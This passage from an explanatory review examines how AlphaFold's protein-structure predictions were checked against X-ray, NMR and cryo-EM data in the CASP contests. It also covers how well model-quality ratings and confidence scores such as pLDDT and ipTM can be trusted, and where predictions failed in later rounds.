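F_obs is the measured amplitude and F_calc the one calculated from the model. Atoms placed at random give an R_free of nearly 0.6. If a crystallographer keeps adjusting a wrong model to fit the other spots, R_free stays high, because those adjustments do not improve the fit to the spots that were set aside.

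How accurate a model must be for molecular replacement depends on the resolution of the data. McCoy and colleagues write that at a resolution better than about 1 Å, a crystallographer can start from a single atom, and at 2.2 Å a short piece of helix may be enough. At 3 Å, a typical crystal requires a model of the whole structure with an RMSD below 1 Å. Ronan Keegan, who helped to test the 2020 predictions for this purpose, gives a rougher limit of 2 Å for the model's error in an article by O'Sullivan (2020), *STFC welcomes exciting breakthrough in the fight against disease*. He adds that AlphaFold2's models were often within 1 Å. Successful molecular replacement is therefore strong evidence for a model at coarse resolution, but much weaker evidence at fine resolution.

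### Why the receptor was a good test

Lupas's data were coarse. His team had already measured structures of the receptor's separate domains by NMR and tried them in molecular replacement, but this failed even though the structures came from the same protein.

Nobody could have leaked the structure to DeepMind, because nobody had solved it. The X-ray data were about ten years old, so nobody could have adjusted the experiment to suit the prediction either. If DeepMind had obtained the other answers dishonestly, its model of this receptor should have been much worse than its other models, and probably useless for solving the crystal structure.

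Because the phases came from AlphaFold2's model, the resulting map was biased towards that model, whether or not it was right. This bias is one reason crystallographers use R_free. The final structure of Af1503 confirmed most of the prediction, but it also differs from the prediction in ways that the bias cannot explain. One of the receptor's two domains is a bundle of four helices, two of them about 75 and 90 Å long. McCoy and colleagues found that the helices bend by an average of 8 to 9 degrees in the crystal but by only 4 to 7 degrees in the model. Over such lengths the difference adds up, so they could not make the model fit at both ends at once. The other domain is compact, and its model fitted unambiguously in one position.

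AlphaFold2's best model of the receptor scored 81.7 on GDT_TS, and the next best group's scored 55.1. These scores are a less independent test than the fit to the X-ray data, because Lupas's team had used AlphaFold2's model to obtain the reference structure. Some of the model's errors may have remained in the reference structure, which would raise AlphaFold2's score. The gap between the two groups is too large for such errors to be the main explanation.

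Many of the other entries were not independent of one another either. Twelve of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted coordinates, sometimes with small changes, from the same public server, tFold, owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

Accounts differ on whether those other models could also have been used to solve the crystal structure. Lupas and colleagues call them poor starting points, with the right overall path but many local errors. McCoy and colleagues write that several of the models submitted to CASP worked, including AlphaFold2's. If McCoy and colleagues are right, the case is weaker evidence of AlphaFold2's lead over its rivals, but it is still good evidence against cheating.

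### How often the predictions could solve a crystal

Laboratories solved other proteins in the same way as Af1503. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that experimenters solved three difficult crystal structures with models from the 2020 round, and used a model to help work out a fourth structure from a fairly blurred cryo-EM map. For one of the crystals, target T1058, the laboratory had already tried related structures, parts of those structures and the CASP servers' predictions. It succeeded by combining AlphaFold2's models with some experimental phase information. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (2021), which describes these cases in detail, explains that the model for the cryo-EM structure helped to trace the backbone and decide which residue belonged where along it.

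These were cases that experimenters brought forward because they needed help, so they do not provide a success rate. McCoy and colleagues tried to provide one. They took all the crystal structures in the round, including one whose target the organisers had cancelled, and attempted to solve each of the 34 with AlphaFold2's models. They solved 31, and 28 of these needed nothing beyond the standard procedure. They solved two more in part and failed with one. (Kryshtafovych and colleagues, summarising tests by Randy Read's group, put the number of inadequate models at two.)

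The predictions for both partially solved structures had large errors. In one protein, a bundle of six helices, the angles of two helices relative to the first helix were wrong by 23 and 42 degrees. The other protein was the giant RNA polymerase, which CASP had divided into nine pieces. Its crystal contains two copies, and the researchers could place 12 of the 18 pieces. The models of the remaining pieces had RMSDs above 2.5 Å, and at a resolution of 3.5 Å the 12 placed pieces were not enough to reveal the rest.

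The one complete failure was a single long helix that winds around copies of itself. AlphaFold2 predicted a gentle curve, but the real helix had a kink of almost 26 degrees. The researchers then solved the structure with a generic helix of 20 residues, which was short enough to fit on either side of the kink. Because a crude model can succeed where a detailed prediction fails, success in molecular replacement is not a simple measure of a model's accuracy.

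The study was also easier than real laboratory work in one respect, because most of the structures were already known and McCoy and colleagues used them to check whether they had placed each model correctly. A researcher with an unsolved crystal can judge the placement only by its fit to the data. An expert would also still have had to correct the solutions by hand to produce finished structures. But DeepMind had finalized the models before the answers were public, and the researchers tested every crystal, including those that gave poor results.

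### When the prediction corrected the experiment

In earlier rounds, assessors could nearly always assume that a difference between a prediction and a reference structure was an error in the prediction, but in 2020 that assumption was no longer safe.

One of the errors was in how an experimental structure matched the protein's sequence to the density. Where a map is unclear, an experimenter may trace the backbone correctly but assign the residues to shifted positions along it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that a laboratory corrected such an error with the help of a model. The correction depended on a proline, a residue whose link to the previous residue can take two forms, called cis and trans. Only about one proline in 15 takes the cis form, and the energies of the two forms are nearly equal. Two prolines in the structure were candidates for the cis form, and the model showed the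 right one as cis. A random choice between them would be right half the time, so this case is little evidence of how accurate AlphaFold2 usually is. It does show how a laboratory can use a prediction as a hint about where to recheck its own data.

A more serious error turned up in an NMR structure. In the NMR experiment that provides most of the information, a peak appears in the spectrum when two hydrogen atoms are within about 5 Å of each other. Its position indicates which two atoms are involved, but often several pairs are possible and the researcher has to choose. The structure can be wrong if the researcher overlooks peaks or assigns them to the wrong atoms.

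Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, went back to the lists of peaks and compared every group's predictions with them directly. Their method does not require anyone to decide which pair of atoms caused a peak. It counts a peak as explained if any of the possible pairs is close together in the model. Recall (R) is the share of peaks that the model explains. Precision (P) is the share of short distances in the model that appear as peaks, with the shortest distances counting most. The two combine into one number:

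F = 2RP / (R + P)

Even a loose chain with no structure explains many of the peaks, because neighbouring atoms in a chain are always close. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale F so that a loose chain scores 0 and the best result possible with the available data scores 1:

DP = (F − F_loose) / (F_best − F_loose)

DP stands for discriminating power. A single accurate model usually scores above 0.6.

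Researchers can test the published structure and the prediction in the same way, by checking how well each fits the peak lists. If anything, this test favors the published structure, because it was built to fit these data, while AlphaFold2 never had them.

For target T1055, part of a protein that the vaccinia virus needs to copy its DNA, the prediction and the NMR structure agreed closely, with a GDT_TS of about 90. AlphaFold2's best model had a DP of 0.63, slightly better than the 0.58 of the best NMR model. The NMR structure still explained 54 peaks that the prediction did not, while the prediction explained only seven that the NMR structure did not. But the prediction had fewer short distances without a matching peak, apparently because it packed the side chains in the protein's core more realistically.

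Target T1029, a 125-residue protein that a cyanobacterium needs to regulate its biofilms, was among AlphaFold2's worst results in the contest. The best model had a GDT_TS of only 47, a score that would normally cast doubt on even the overall path of the chain. The published NMR structure looked sound. It satisfied the distances the laboratory had used to build it and agreed adequately with separate measurements of bond directions, and the Protein Data Bank's standard validation report showed no serious problem.

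The NMR structure of T1029 was wrong. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* describes a test with a method called ANSURR, which uses NMR frequencies to estimate how flexible each part of the backbone is and compares this with the flexibility expected from the structure. By this measure, 51% of the predictions for T1029 were better than the best NMR model. The cause was the laboratory's list of peaks. The structure fitted this list, but the list lacked many peaks that were present in the spectra.

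Researchers went through the spectra again, calculated a new structure from the fuller list of peaks, and used AlphaFold2's predictions to guide its refinement. The new structure closely resembled AlphaFold2's, but that alone would prove little because the prediction had guided the work. The stronger evidence is that the missing peaks were in the original spectra, and that the prediction also had a better ANSURR score, which does not depend on those peaks. According to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, the revised structure also agreed better with the measured bond directions than the old one did.

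CASP's score for T1029 was thus misleading. The assessors followed their rules, but they had compared a good prediction with a bad reference structure. A blind contest's scoring assumes the reference is correct, so finding the error required going back to the measurements.

### A protein that moves

Checking models against the NMR data does not always favour AlphaFold2. Target T1027 was a luciferase, an enzyme that a marine animal uses to produce blue light. AlphaFold2's best model scored 67 on GDT_TS, another poor result by its standards, and this time the NMR structure fitted the peaks better. The NMR models had DP scores of 0.64 to 0.68, while AlphaFold2's highest was 0.58.

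The two structures differ in what fills a groove in the middle of the protein. In the NMR structure, a helix from the beginning of the chain lies there. In AlphaFold2's models, the beginning of the chain is loose, and the end of the chain forms a helix there instead. The groove cannot hold both helices at once. Other NMR measurements show that several parts of this protein, including the end of the chain, move a great deal.

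Huang and colleagues found some peaks that only AlphaFold2's arrangement explains. They suggest that the protein may switch between the two arrangements and spend a small part of its time in the predicted one. But the NMR frequencies, which are averages over all the molecules in the sample, show no sign of the helix that AlphaFold2 predicted at the end of the chain, so the predicted arrangement is rare if it exists.

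AlphaFold2 did get some details right. The luciferase has five disulfide bonds between pairs of cysteines. The NMR data had established three of these bonds and left two possible ways of pairing the other four cysteines. AlphaFold2 predicted the pairing that the experimenters considered more likely.

A biologist with only the prediction would still have been misled about the protein's usual shape. Comparing AlphaFold2's five models would not have helped, because they all had the same helix at the end of the chain. McCoy and colleagues noticed the same problem in the crystal structures. When crystallographers use several related proteins as models, the places where the proteins differ from one another tend to be the places where they differ from the target. AlphaFold2's five models were usually almost identical, even where all of them were wrong, so McCoy and colleagues had to rely on AlphaFold2's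 own error estimate for each residue to decide which parts to remove.

The comparison for T1027 is also a little less decisive than the one for T1029. The experimenters had fitted their structure to the same peaks that Huang and colleagues used to judge it, so it should be expected to do well. A prediction that explains the peaks better than the experimental structure is more surprising and therefore carries more weight.

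### Tests after 2020

In the December 2020 mailing-list thread, a crystallographer who signed as jon wrote that the way to settle everyone's doubts was for DeepMind to publish its code and let independent experts use the system. Those experts could use AlphaFold2 from July 2021, and many compared its predictions with their own measurements.

Crystallographers had the most direct use for AlphaFold's predictions. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review of the system's validation, cites many structures that laboratories solved by molecular replacement with these predictions, in some cases after every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. One of the proteins had a fold that nobody had seen before, and another was artificial. The review also cites work by Terwilliger and colleagues which suggests that software starting from AlphaFold's predictions can now solve the phase problem largely automatically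 for a high percentage of structures. An attempt to measure this percentage is more informative than a long list of successes that laboratories chose to publish, because such a list reveals little about how often the method fails.

*Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* describes a search for proteins whose structures DeepMind had not used in training and whose raw NMR data were public. The researchers found nine, all small. AlphaFold2's models of all nine fitted the data well and closely resembled the structures that laboratories had derived from extensive measurements. The researchers call the structures "blind", but in a weaker sense than CASP does. The answers were public when they ran the system, so the test relies on DeepMind's records of what it used for training. The small number of qualifying proteins shows how seldom laboratories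 had deposited the raw data that such a comparison needs.

Results from cryo-EM were more mixed. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, adjusted the best predictions for the seven cryo-EM targets to fit the measured density maps. The adjusted models came close to the reference structures, and in some regions fitted the maps better than those structures did. Where the adjustment worked badly, the reference structure also tended to fit the map badly and the entrants' predictions to disagree. Hryc and Baker (2022), in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, ran AlphaFold2 on a standard collection of cryo-EM data and on three sets of virus data. Many of the models were reasonably accurate, but they warn that the system can also produce incorrect structures, which a researcher may accept if there is no experimental map to compare them with.

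### Whether the biology comes out right

A model can fit most of the data and still be wrong about the part that matters to a biologist, so CASP invites the scientists who measured the structures to examine the predictions themselves. *Target highlights in CASP14* includes a protein that the chickenpox virus uses to fuse with human cells. The organisers gave this target only to servers, so AlphaFold2 did not predict it. The laboratory that measured the structure had studied the protein to learn how an antibody blocks infection. The best server's model had an overall score of 90, but its RMSDs were about 5 and 3 Å in the two regions where the antibody mainly binds.

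*Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) collects similar judgements from the 2024 round. One laboratory had measured the complex that a bornavirus uses to copy its genes, and judged that 34 of the 71 models would have led it to similar biological conclusions. Another had measured a fibre from a virus that infects bacteria, a stiff rod about 500 Å long. Of the 63 groups, 33 predicted most of the fibre's separate segments well but folded the whole fibre into a ball. A biologist could notice this mistake without a detailed structure, because ordinary electron micrographs of the virus show the fibres sticking out from its tail.

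### Experiments that start from predictions

As laboratories come to rely on AlphaFold, the structures they determine become less independent of it. McCoy and colleagues point out that where a density map is weak, a crystallographer may do better to keep the predicted shape than to guess. They expect that in extreme cases X-ray data will be needed only to verify a model, and that poorer data than before may be enough. NMR laboratories have begun to use predictions in a similar way. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold for use in solution NMR* explains how to take distances from the confident parts of a prediction and use them to decide which atoms produced which peaks. In the test case, this method assigned 76% of the peaks.

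These methods save work, and they probably lead to better structures when the prediction is accurate. But if AlphaFold's prediction is wrong in a region where the data are weak, the error may now enter the Protein Data Bank as an experimental result. A later contest that used this structure as a reference would reward a system for repeating the mistake. Comparing the prediction with the original spots, peaks or density maps would avoid part of this problem, if the laboratory had deposited them and they contained enough information about that region.

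## Judging predictions when the answer is missing

Most biologists who look up an AlphaFold prediction have no diffraction spots or density map to compare it with. They have to decide how far to trust it before anyone has measured the protein, and for many proteins nobody will. CASP's organisers have long tested whether programs can help them decide.

### Rating a model without the reference structure

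In CASP's accuracy-estimation category, entrants receive models made by other groups' servers and estimate how closely each one matches a reference structure they cannot see. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 70 rating methods of two kinds in the 2020 round.

A single-model method examines only the model itself. It may check, for example, whether oily side chains are buried and whether the atoms pack together as they do in measured proteins. A consensus method compares many models of the same protein and favours those that resemble the rest. In its simplest form, the rating of model i is

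C_i = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ S_ij

where n is the number of models, S_ij is the similarity of models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The reasoning is that programs make different mistakes, so a feature that many models share is probably right.

The organisers judge a rating method mainly by its loss, which is the GDT_TS of the best model minus the GDT_TS of the model the method ranked first. In 2020 the best methods of both kinds had an average loss of about 10 points. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Protein model accuracy estimation empowered by deep learning and inter-residue distance prediction*, report losses of 7.3 to 8.1 points for their three entries, which compared multiple models. The organisers considered such losses small enough for the methods to be useful.

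None of these figures covers AlphaFold2, because the category used only server models and DeepMind had not entered a server. The organisers learned how the raters would score DeepMind's models from a separate project earlier that year.

### Ten coronavirus proteins

In February 2020, a month after the genome sequence of SARS-CoV-2 became public, the CASP organisers examined 29 of the virus's proteins. They selected ten for which part or all of the sequence had no reliable relative among the known structures. As Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues describe in *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment*, the organisers asked the CASP community to model the ten proteins and work out which models biologists should use. Raters in CASP had never before had to choose models for a real problem with no reference structure due at the end.

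In the first round, which opened in March, 47 groups submitted more than 1,500 models in the three weeks allowed. About 30 methods were then used to rate the models, but they did not all rank the same model first for any of the ten proteins. For most proteins, more than ten different models came first under at least one method.

The organisers published all the models, held two video conferences and set up a group chat. The participants compared models and discussed where one domain ended and the next began. In a second round in May, 33 groups submitted about 1,500 more models. Meanwhile, Česlovas Venclovas's group at Vilnius University wrote a program called EMA-jury to extract a recommendation from the conflicting ratings. It pools the raters' top choices and selects the models most typical of that pool. On server models from the 2018 contest, its choices averaged 0.622 on a scale from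 0 to 1, compared with 0.574 for simple consensus. Perfect choices would have averaged 0.640.

Few biologists used the models. Kryshtafovych (2020) wrote in *CASP-covid*, his slides for the December conference, that the dream "If you build it, they will come" had not materialised. By then, two laboratories at Berkeley had solved two of the ten structures, ORF3a and ORF8, so the organisers could check the ratings.

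Entrants submitted 153 full-chain models of ORF3a in the first round, and only six scored above 40 on GDT_TS. Five were DeepMind's and scored from 45 to 59. The sixth, which scored 42, came from a group that had tried to refine one of DeepMind's models and made it worse. Of the 30 methods used to rate the models, only one, from David Baker's laboratory, ranked any of the six first, and that was the one that scored 42. EMA-jury also selected much less accurate models. With 30 random picks, about 30 × 6 / 153 = 1.2 would have been among the six, so the rating methods did no better than chance at finding a good model.

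The human experts did not do noticeably better. DeepMind's models of ORF3a were public before the second round, in which DeepMind did not take part. The best of them scored 63 on the second of the protein's two domains, but none of the 79 new models that other groups submitted for this domain reached 40. If the discussion had convinced people that DeepMind's model was right, somebody would probably have submitted something close to it, though some groups may have preferred to test their own methods rather than build on a competitor's model.

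ORF8 was different, because DeepMind had not modelled it and there was no good model to find. The best of 181 models scored 26, partly because nearly all the entrants had included the first 15 residues, a signal peptide absent from the finished protein. The organisers removed these residues and reused ORF8 as a target in the main contest that summer. AlphaFold2's best model scored 87.0 and the runner-up's scored 42.9.

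After the contest, the organisers added five of DeepMind's models to each of three sets, one for ORF8 and one for each domain of ORF3a, and asked for new ratings. Of the four established methods whose results they report, three ranked a DeepMind model first for one domain of ORF3a, and two did so for the other. For ORF8, according to the paper's text, only one method, VoroMQA-dark, recognised AlphaFold2's models, but a figure caption lists two. VoroMQA-dark ranked the models correctly, but its scores did not reflect how much better AlphaFold2's were. It gave the best model 67 out of 100 and gave more than 50 to some models whose GDT_TS was below 20. *ModFOLD8*, a paper on another of the four methods, reports that the method's ratings of individual residues could roughly distinguish the better and worse parts of DeepMind's models.

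In their overview of the 2020 contest, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that only one rating method selected an AlphaFold model as the best, for only one target. This is hard to match to the detailed results, in which no method put one of DeepMind's own ORF3a models first during the original exercise. Either way, the evidence is thin, because no good model of ORF8 was available at the time and the exercise therefore tested the raters' ability to recognise a good model on only one protein. The 30 failures on that protein were not independent, since many of the methods work in similar ways. DeepMind's best model of ORF3a also had inaccurate loops and inaccurate helices where two copies of the protein join, which could have lowered its ratings. The exercise showed that the raters could miss the best model when it mattered, but one or two proteins are too few to show how often they would.

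### Why the raters missed the best models

One group had found a good answer, but 30 methods for checking answers failed to identify it, even though checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the likely explanation differs between the two kinds of method.

Consensus methods penalise a model that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose nine out of ten models of a protein share the same mistake and have a similarity of 80 with one another, while the tenth is correct and has a similarity of 30 with each of the nine. Each wrong model gets a rating of (8 × 80 + 30) / 9, or about 74, and the correct model gets 30. Adding more models with the same mistake would not raise the correct model's rating. The method works only if the best models are near the centre of the group, as they usually were before DeepMind's lead became so large. That may be why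 EMA-jury did well on the 2018 server models and badly on ORF3a.

A consensus method also counts copied models as separate votes, and many of the models for the receptor Af1503 were copies.

Single-model methods do not have this problem, but their developers tune them on models from existing programs. A new kind of program may produce models with unusual features, which these methods may wrongly score as faults. The organisers note that developers had met this difficulty before, and that it is hard to devise a single-model method that works for models from every kind of program.

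Earlier contests had not revealed either weakness. Assessors had compared ratings with reference structures for more than a decade and seen good progress, but always on models produced by the programs of the time. After the coronavirus exercise, the organisers wrote that CASP should carefully reconsider how it assesses accuracy estimates.

### AlphaFold's own estimate

CASP also requires every group to submit error estimates for the atoms in its own models. AlphaFold2 produces these estimates and the coordinates with the same network. Its main confidence score, pLDDT, is its prediction of how its model would score on the local distance difference test (LDDT) if the reference structure were available.

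LDDT compares distances within the model to distances within the reference structure. The software takes pairs of atoms that lie within 15 Å of each other in the reference structure and finds the percentage whose distance in the model is correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average:

LDDT = (D0.5 + D1 + D2 + D4) / 4

Software can calculate LDDT for a single residue using only the atom pairs that involve that residue. Before AlphaFold2, CASP asked predictors to estimate how many ångströms each atom was from its true position. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, explain that this distance depends on how the assessor superimposes the two structures. When two domains meet at the wrong angle, as in LmrP, aligning one misplaces all of the other. LDDT needs no superposition, and most of its atom pairs lie within one domain, so a residue's score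 mainly reflects its surroundings. In 2022, CASP made predicted LDDT (pLDDT) its standard for these estimates.

DeepMind trained the confidence score along with the rest of the network. After each training prediction, software calculates the real LDDT of every residue and adjusts the weights to bring the predicted score closer to it. The network thus learns to recognize its likely mistakes, and it can use information unavailable to an outside rater, such as its internal tables for the sequence alignment and the residue pairs.

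This training alone would not justify trusting the score. A network can learn to predict its errors on the training proteins and still be overconfident about new ones. The assessors of 2020 could test AlphaFold2's estimates because DeepMind had submitted them with the models, before the reference structures were public. They used a measure called ASE, which first converts each error into a number between 0 and 1:

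S(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

ASE = 1 − (average difference between S(estimated error) and S(actual error))

S is near 1 for errors much smaller than the constant d₀ and near 0 for errors much larger. If d₀ is 5 Å, a residue with an estimated error of 1 Å and an actual error of 2 Å has S values of 0.96 and 0.86, a difference of 0.10. If every residue were like this, ASE would be 0.90. AlphaFold2's average ASE in CASP14 was 0.91.

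That figure slightly overstates how good the confidence estimates were. Most of AlphaFold2's residues were in nearly the right place, so a system that predicted a small error everywhere would also have scored well. A better test is whether confidence drops where the model is wrong, and the results differed between the two coronavirus proteins. On ORF8, AlphaFold2's estimates for its best model scored 92.7 out of 100, while ProQ3D, the best of the outside methods, scored 88.5. On ORF3a, DeepMind's estimates from the spring scored 72.7, against 85.4 for ProQ3D, and failed to identify any of the unreliable regions in the model.

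Jumper and colleagues compared pLDDT, AlphaFold2's confidence score, with actual LDDT on a large sample of structures that had entered the Protein Data Bank after the model's training data ended. They found that pLDDT reliably predicted actual LDDT. This was DeepMind's own analysis of public structures, so it is weaker evidence than a blind test, but it covered many more proteins.

In 2020, some of AlphaFold2's worst error estimates were for targets with doubtful reference structures, such as the NMR targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore suggest that a low ASE could be a warning about the reference structure. But laboratories have also found confident predictions that were wrong, so a low ASE is only a reason to recheck the data.

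### Outside raters and self-estimates in 2024

In the 2024 round, CASP16, raters had the harder task of picking the best five models from a pool of about 8,040 for most targets. A group called MassiveFold had generated the pool by running AlphaFold2 many times with varied settings. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 24 single-chain targets on which the models differed substantially in quality. The best outside methods had a median loss of about 0.05 on the LDDT scale, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.02 for AlphaFold2's own confidence scores.

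All of these models came from AlphaFold2, so the test suited its confidence score. In the earlier coronavirus exercise, raters had to compare models from dozens of unrelated programs. A biologist with one model from AlphaFold and another from a different program has to make the same kind of comparison, and the two confidence scores may not be on the same scale.

Complexes of several chains were harder to rate. When raters had to choose the model with the most accurate contacts between chains, the best method did slightly worse than a simple consensus of all the submitted models. Fadini and colleagues ranked the methods on several measures combined and found a few that beat this consensus. The consensus has little practical use because it needs hundreds of models from different groups. For complexes of different proteins, choosing from the MassiveFold set by AlphaFold2's own scores gave better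 models than the outside raters chose.

Fadini and colleagues also checked how close the raters came to picking the best of the 8,040 models, using the best choice any group made for each target. The true ranks of these choices averaged 147 by a measure of overall shape and 62 by a measure of the contacts between chains. These ranks understate how well the raters did, because for some targets hundreds of models were practically identical. For ten targets on each measure, at least one group picked the best model.

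Confidence scores had meanwhile improved. Fadini and colleagues compared predicted accuracy (pLDDT) with actual accuracy (LDDT) for 54 groups, and all the best results came from groups that used AlphaFold 3, which scores each atom instead of each residue. They also tested whether the scores help to solve crystal structures, and found that giving more weight to the confident parts of a model raised its expected agreement with the experimental data (the log-likelihood gain) by about 15% on average.

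Most groups passed on AlphaFold's confidence scores with little or no change, so good results from several groups do not independently confirm one another. One exception was the SHORTLE group, which used no deep learning. It compared statistical features of each model with those of 6,000 high-resolution experimental structures, and it was the most consistent across single chains and both kinds of complex in the MassiveFold test.

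### What a confidence of 0.8 means

For complexes, many biologists rely on a score called ipTM. AlphaFold estimates, for each pair of residues, how far residue j would be from its true position if the model and the real structure were aligned on residue i. This is the predicted aligned error, PAE_ij. The score uses only pairs in different chains:

ipTM = max over i of the average over j of 1 / (1 + (PAE_ij / d₀)²)

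Here d₀ depends on the size of the chains. If every such error were equal to d₀, ipTM would be 0.5. ipTM always lies between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't make it a probability, and users easily misread 0.8 as an 80% chance that the model is right.

Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson measured how misleading it is to read ipTM, AlphaFold's confidence score for an interface, as a probability of success in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (preprint, October 2026). They used 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of antibodies bound to their targets and defined success by DockQ, a score for how well a predicted interface matches the measured one. At the threshold for a high-quality interface, ipTM ranked the models well. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful model, the successful one had the higher ipTM about 93% of the time. But as a probability, ipTM differed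 from the actual success rate by 0.33 on average, mostly because it was too high.

The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the success rate observed at about that score in solved cases. The method requires that the rate never fall as the score rises, so the ranking stays the same apart from ties. The average gap fell to 0.01.

The correction did not transfer reliably to other proteins. When Sagadinov and colleagues fitted it to one general set of complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from AlphaFold's public database, the gap at the medium-quality threshold was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the uncorrected score. At the high-quality threshold the correction still helped, reducing the gap from 0.31 to 0.08. About 30 solved complexes from the new set were enough to fit a correction that beat the uncorrected score at the less strict thresholds.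 But a biologist cannot check whether the confidence score is as reliable as it is elsewhere for a kind of complex that no laboratory has measured.

Confidence scores also estimate only whether the predicted shape is right. LoPrete and Jeremić (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested proteins designed to bind the metal terbium. Of 90 designs chosen with the help of structural confidence, 15 bound it, compared with 80 of 96 designs from a model trained on binding measurements. Both researchers work for the company that developed the second model. The two sets also differed in how the proteins were designed, not just in how they were chosen, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the confidence scores. A more informative result is that, within each set, no confidence score consistently separated the proteins that bound terbium from those that did not.

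### Coding agents choosing between their own attempts

In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested systems that have no built-in confidence score of this kind. They gave targets from the 2024 contest to 12 coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, and did not let them use other neural networks. The best agent averaged 56.9 on GDT_TS with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it.

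An agent that makes several attempts at a protein has to decide which one to submit. One way is to calculate the energy of each structure, since a protein's natural shape should have a low energy. Zheng and colleagues tried this with Rosetta, a widely used modelling program, and with a traditional force field, a set of equations for the forces between atoms. Using these energies to select the better of two attempts by the same agent barely outperformed random guessing.

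Energy calculations can still be useful. In 2021 Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that existing scoring functions seemed able to identify the lowest-energy structure, and that the difficulty was in searching for it. But a function that can recognise a nearly perfect structure may still be poor at ranking two flawed ones. A few overlapping atoms can raise the energy of a model with the right overall fold above that of a neatly packed model with the wrong one. Two attempts by the same agent may also be almost equally good, which makes it hard to choose between them, though a wrong choice then does little harm.

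## Later contests and stress tests: where the reliability ends

After DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code in 2021, most CASP entrants built their own methods around it. The rounds of 2022, 2024 and 2026 therefore tested one family of networks on many kinds of molecule, some very unlike the single proteins of 2020. The entries also became less independent, so when AlphaFold gets a molecule wrong, most entrants now tend to get it wrong too.

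### Complexes of several chains

Predictions of complexes, which are proteins made of several chains, had been weak in 2020. DeepMind then retrained a network much like AlphaFold2 on complexes and released it as AlphaFold-Multimer. In the next round, CASP15, entrants produced at least one successful model for 37 of 41 complexes (90%), compared with 31% in 2020, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

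A successful model had to score above 0.5 on each of four measures that run from 0 to 1, two for the surfaces where chains meet and two for the overall shape. This standard is lenient because a model can pass with many wrong contacts, and only one group has to succeed. Still, leniency alone cannot explain why the share of successes nearly tripled.

The interface contact score (ICS), one of the interface measures, is based on pairs of residues that touch across the boundary between two chains. It combines recall (R) and precision (P) with the same formula that Huang and colleagues used for NMR peaks. If a real interface has 20 contacts and a model has 25, of which 18 are real, then R is 0.9, P is 0.72 and the ICS is 0.8. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report in their overview of CASP16, the 2024 round, that the best models of the 40 complexes averaged about 0.8. They do not know how much experimental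 error limits this score, but they think the limit is higher than 0.8, so predicted complexes have probably not reached the accuracy of experiments. Scores had risen slightly since 2022, perhaps partly because the targets were easier.

A biologist who runs one program cannot pick the best model from 87 groups, so the results of individual groups are more informative to them. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the 2024 complexes to high accuracy. On about half of the targets, most groups scored below 0.5 on DockQ, roughly the level of a medium-quality interface.

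Earlier rounds had also made the task easier than real research by telling entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contains, which laboratories often cannot determine without solving the structure. In 2024 the organisers at first withheld these numbers for 28 of the 40 complexes. Many groups worked them out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes. Their first-choice models still improved once the organisers supplied the right numbers.

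This change exposed a loophole in the scoring. The standard software matches each chain of the real complex to the best-fitting chain in the model and ignores any model chains left over. An entrant unsure how two proteins fit together could have submitted one model containing several arrangements and received credit for whichever came closest. Zhang and colleagues closed the loophole by also comparing the model to the real complex and taking the lower of the two scores.

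### Single proteins reach a plateau

Entrants in 2024 had little left to improve on single proteins. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best model submitted for each unit they scored had the right fold. The best GDT_TS scores had risen a little between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, although AlphaFold 3 had become available as a web server at the start of the 2024 season. DeepMind did not enter, but the bioinformatician Arne Elofsson submitted models from the server. These did slightly worse than the models from the best group, Yang-Server, which also used AlphaFold and worked mainly on building better sequence alignments.

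Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the predictions agree with experiments about as well as experimental error allows. A plateau could also mean that everyone had reached the limits of the same network. The assessors have some evidence for the first explanation, since predictions agreed less well with reference structures that had poorer resolution or broke more of the known rules of protein geometry. But large and complicated proteins are hard both to measure and to predict, which could also explain this correlation. The cryo-EM maps provided more direct evidence. By checking how well the models and the reference structures fitted the maps, the assessor found possible improvements to three of the reference structures.

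Most of the remaining errors were in large proteins. Of the 21 units whose best model scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. GDT_TS accounts for part of this effect, because a small error in an angle lowers the score more in a long chain. Models of membrane proteins, which many people expected to be difficult, were as accurate as models of other proteins, but the last three rounds contained only 15 membrane protein units.

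A few failures had causes that matter outside the contest. Target T1207-D1 was a stretch of a bird virus's polyprotein, a long chain that the virus cuts into separate proteins. The stretch made in the laboratory began partway through one of these proteins and ended partway through the next. Most models showed its last part as an extended helix, as it probably is in the complete protein. In the measured structure, that part folds back and joins a sheet. Yuan and colleagues suspect that cutting the chain changed its shape, and work on related viruses supports this. Other researchers had already found that AlphaFold2's predictions change too little when a protein is cut or mutated. However, four of the five models from Björn Wallner's group resembled the measured structure, so entrants could reach answers other than AlphaFold's usual one.

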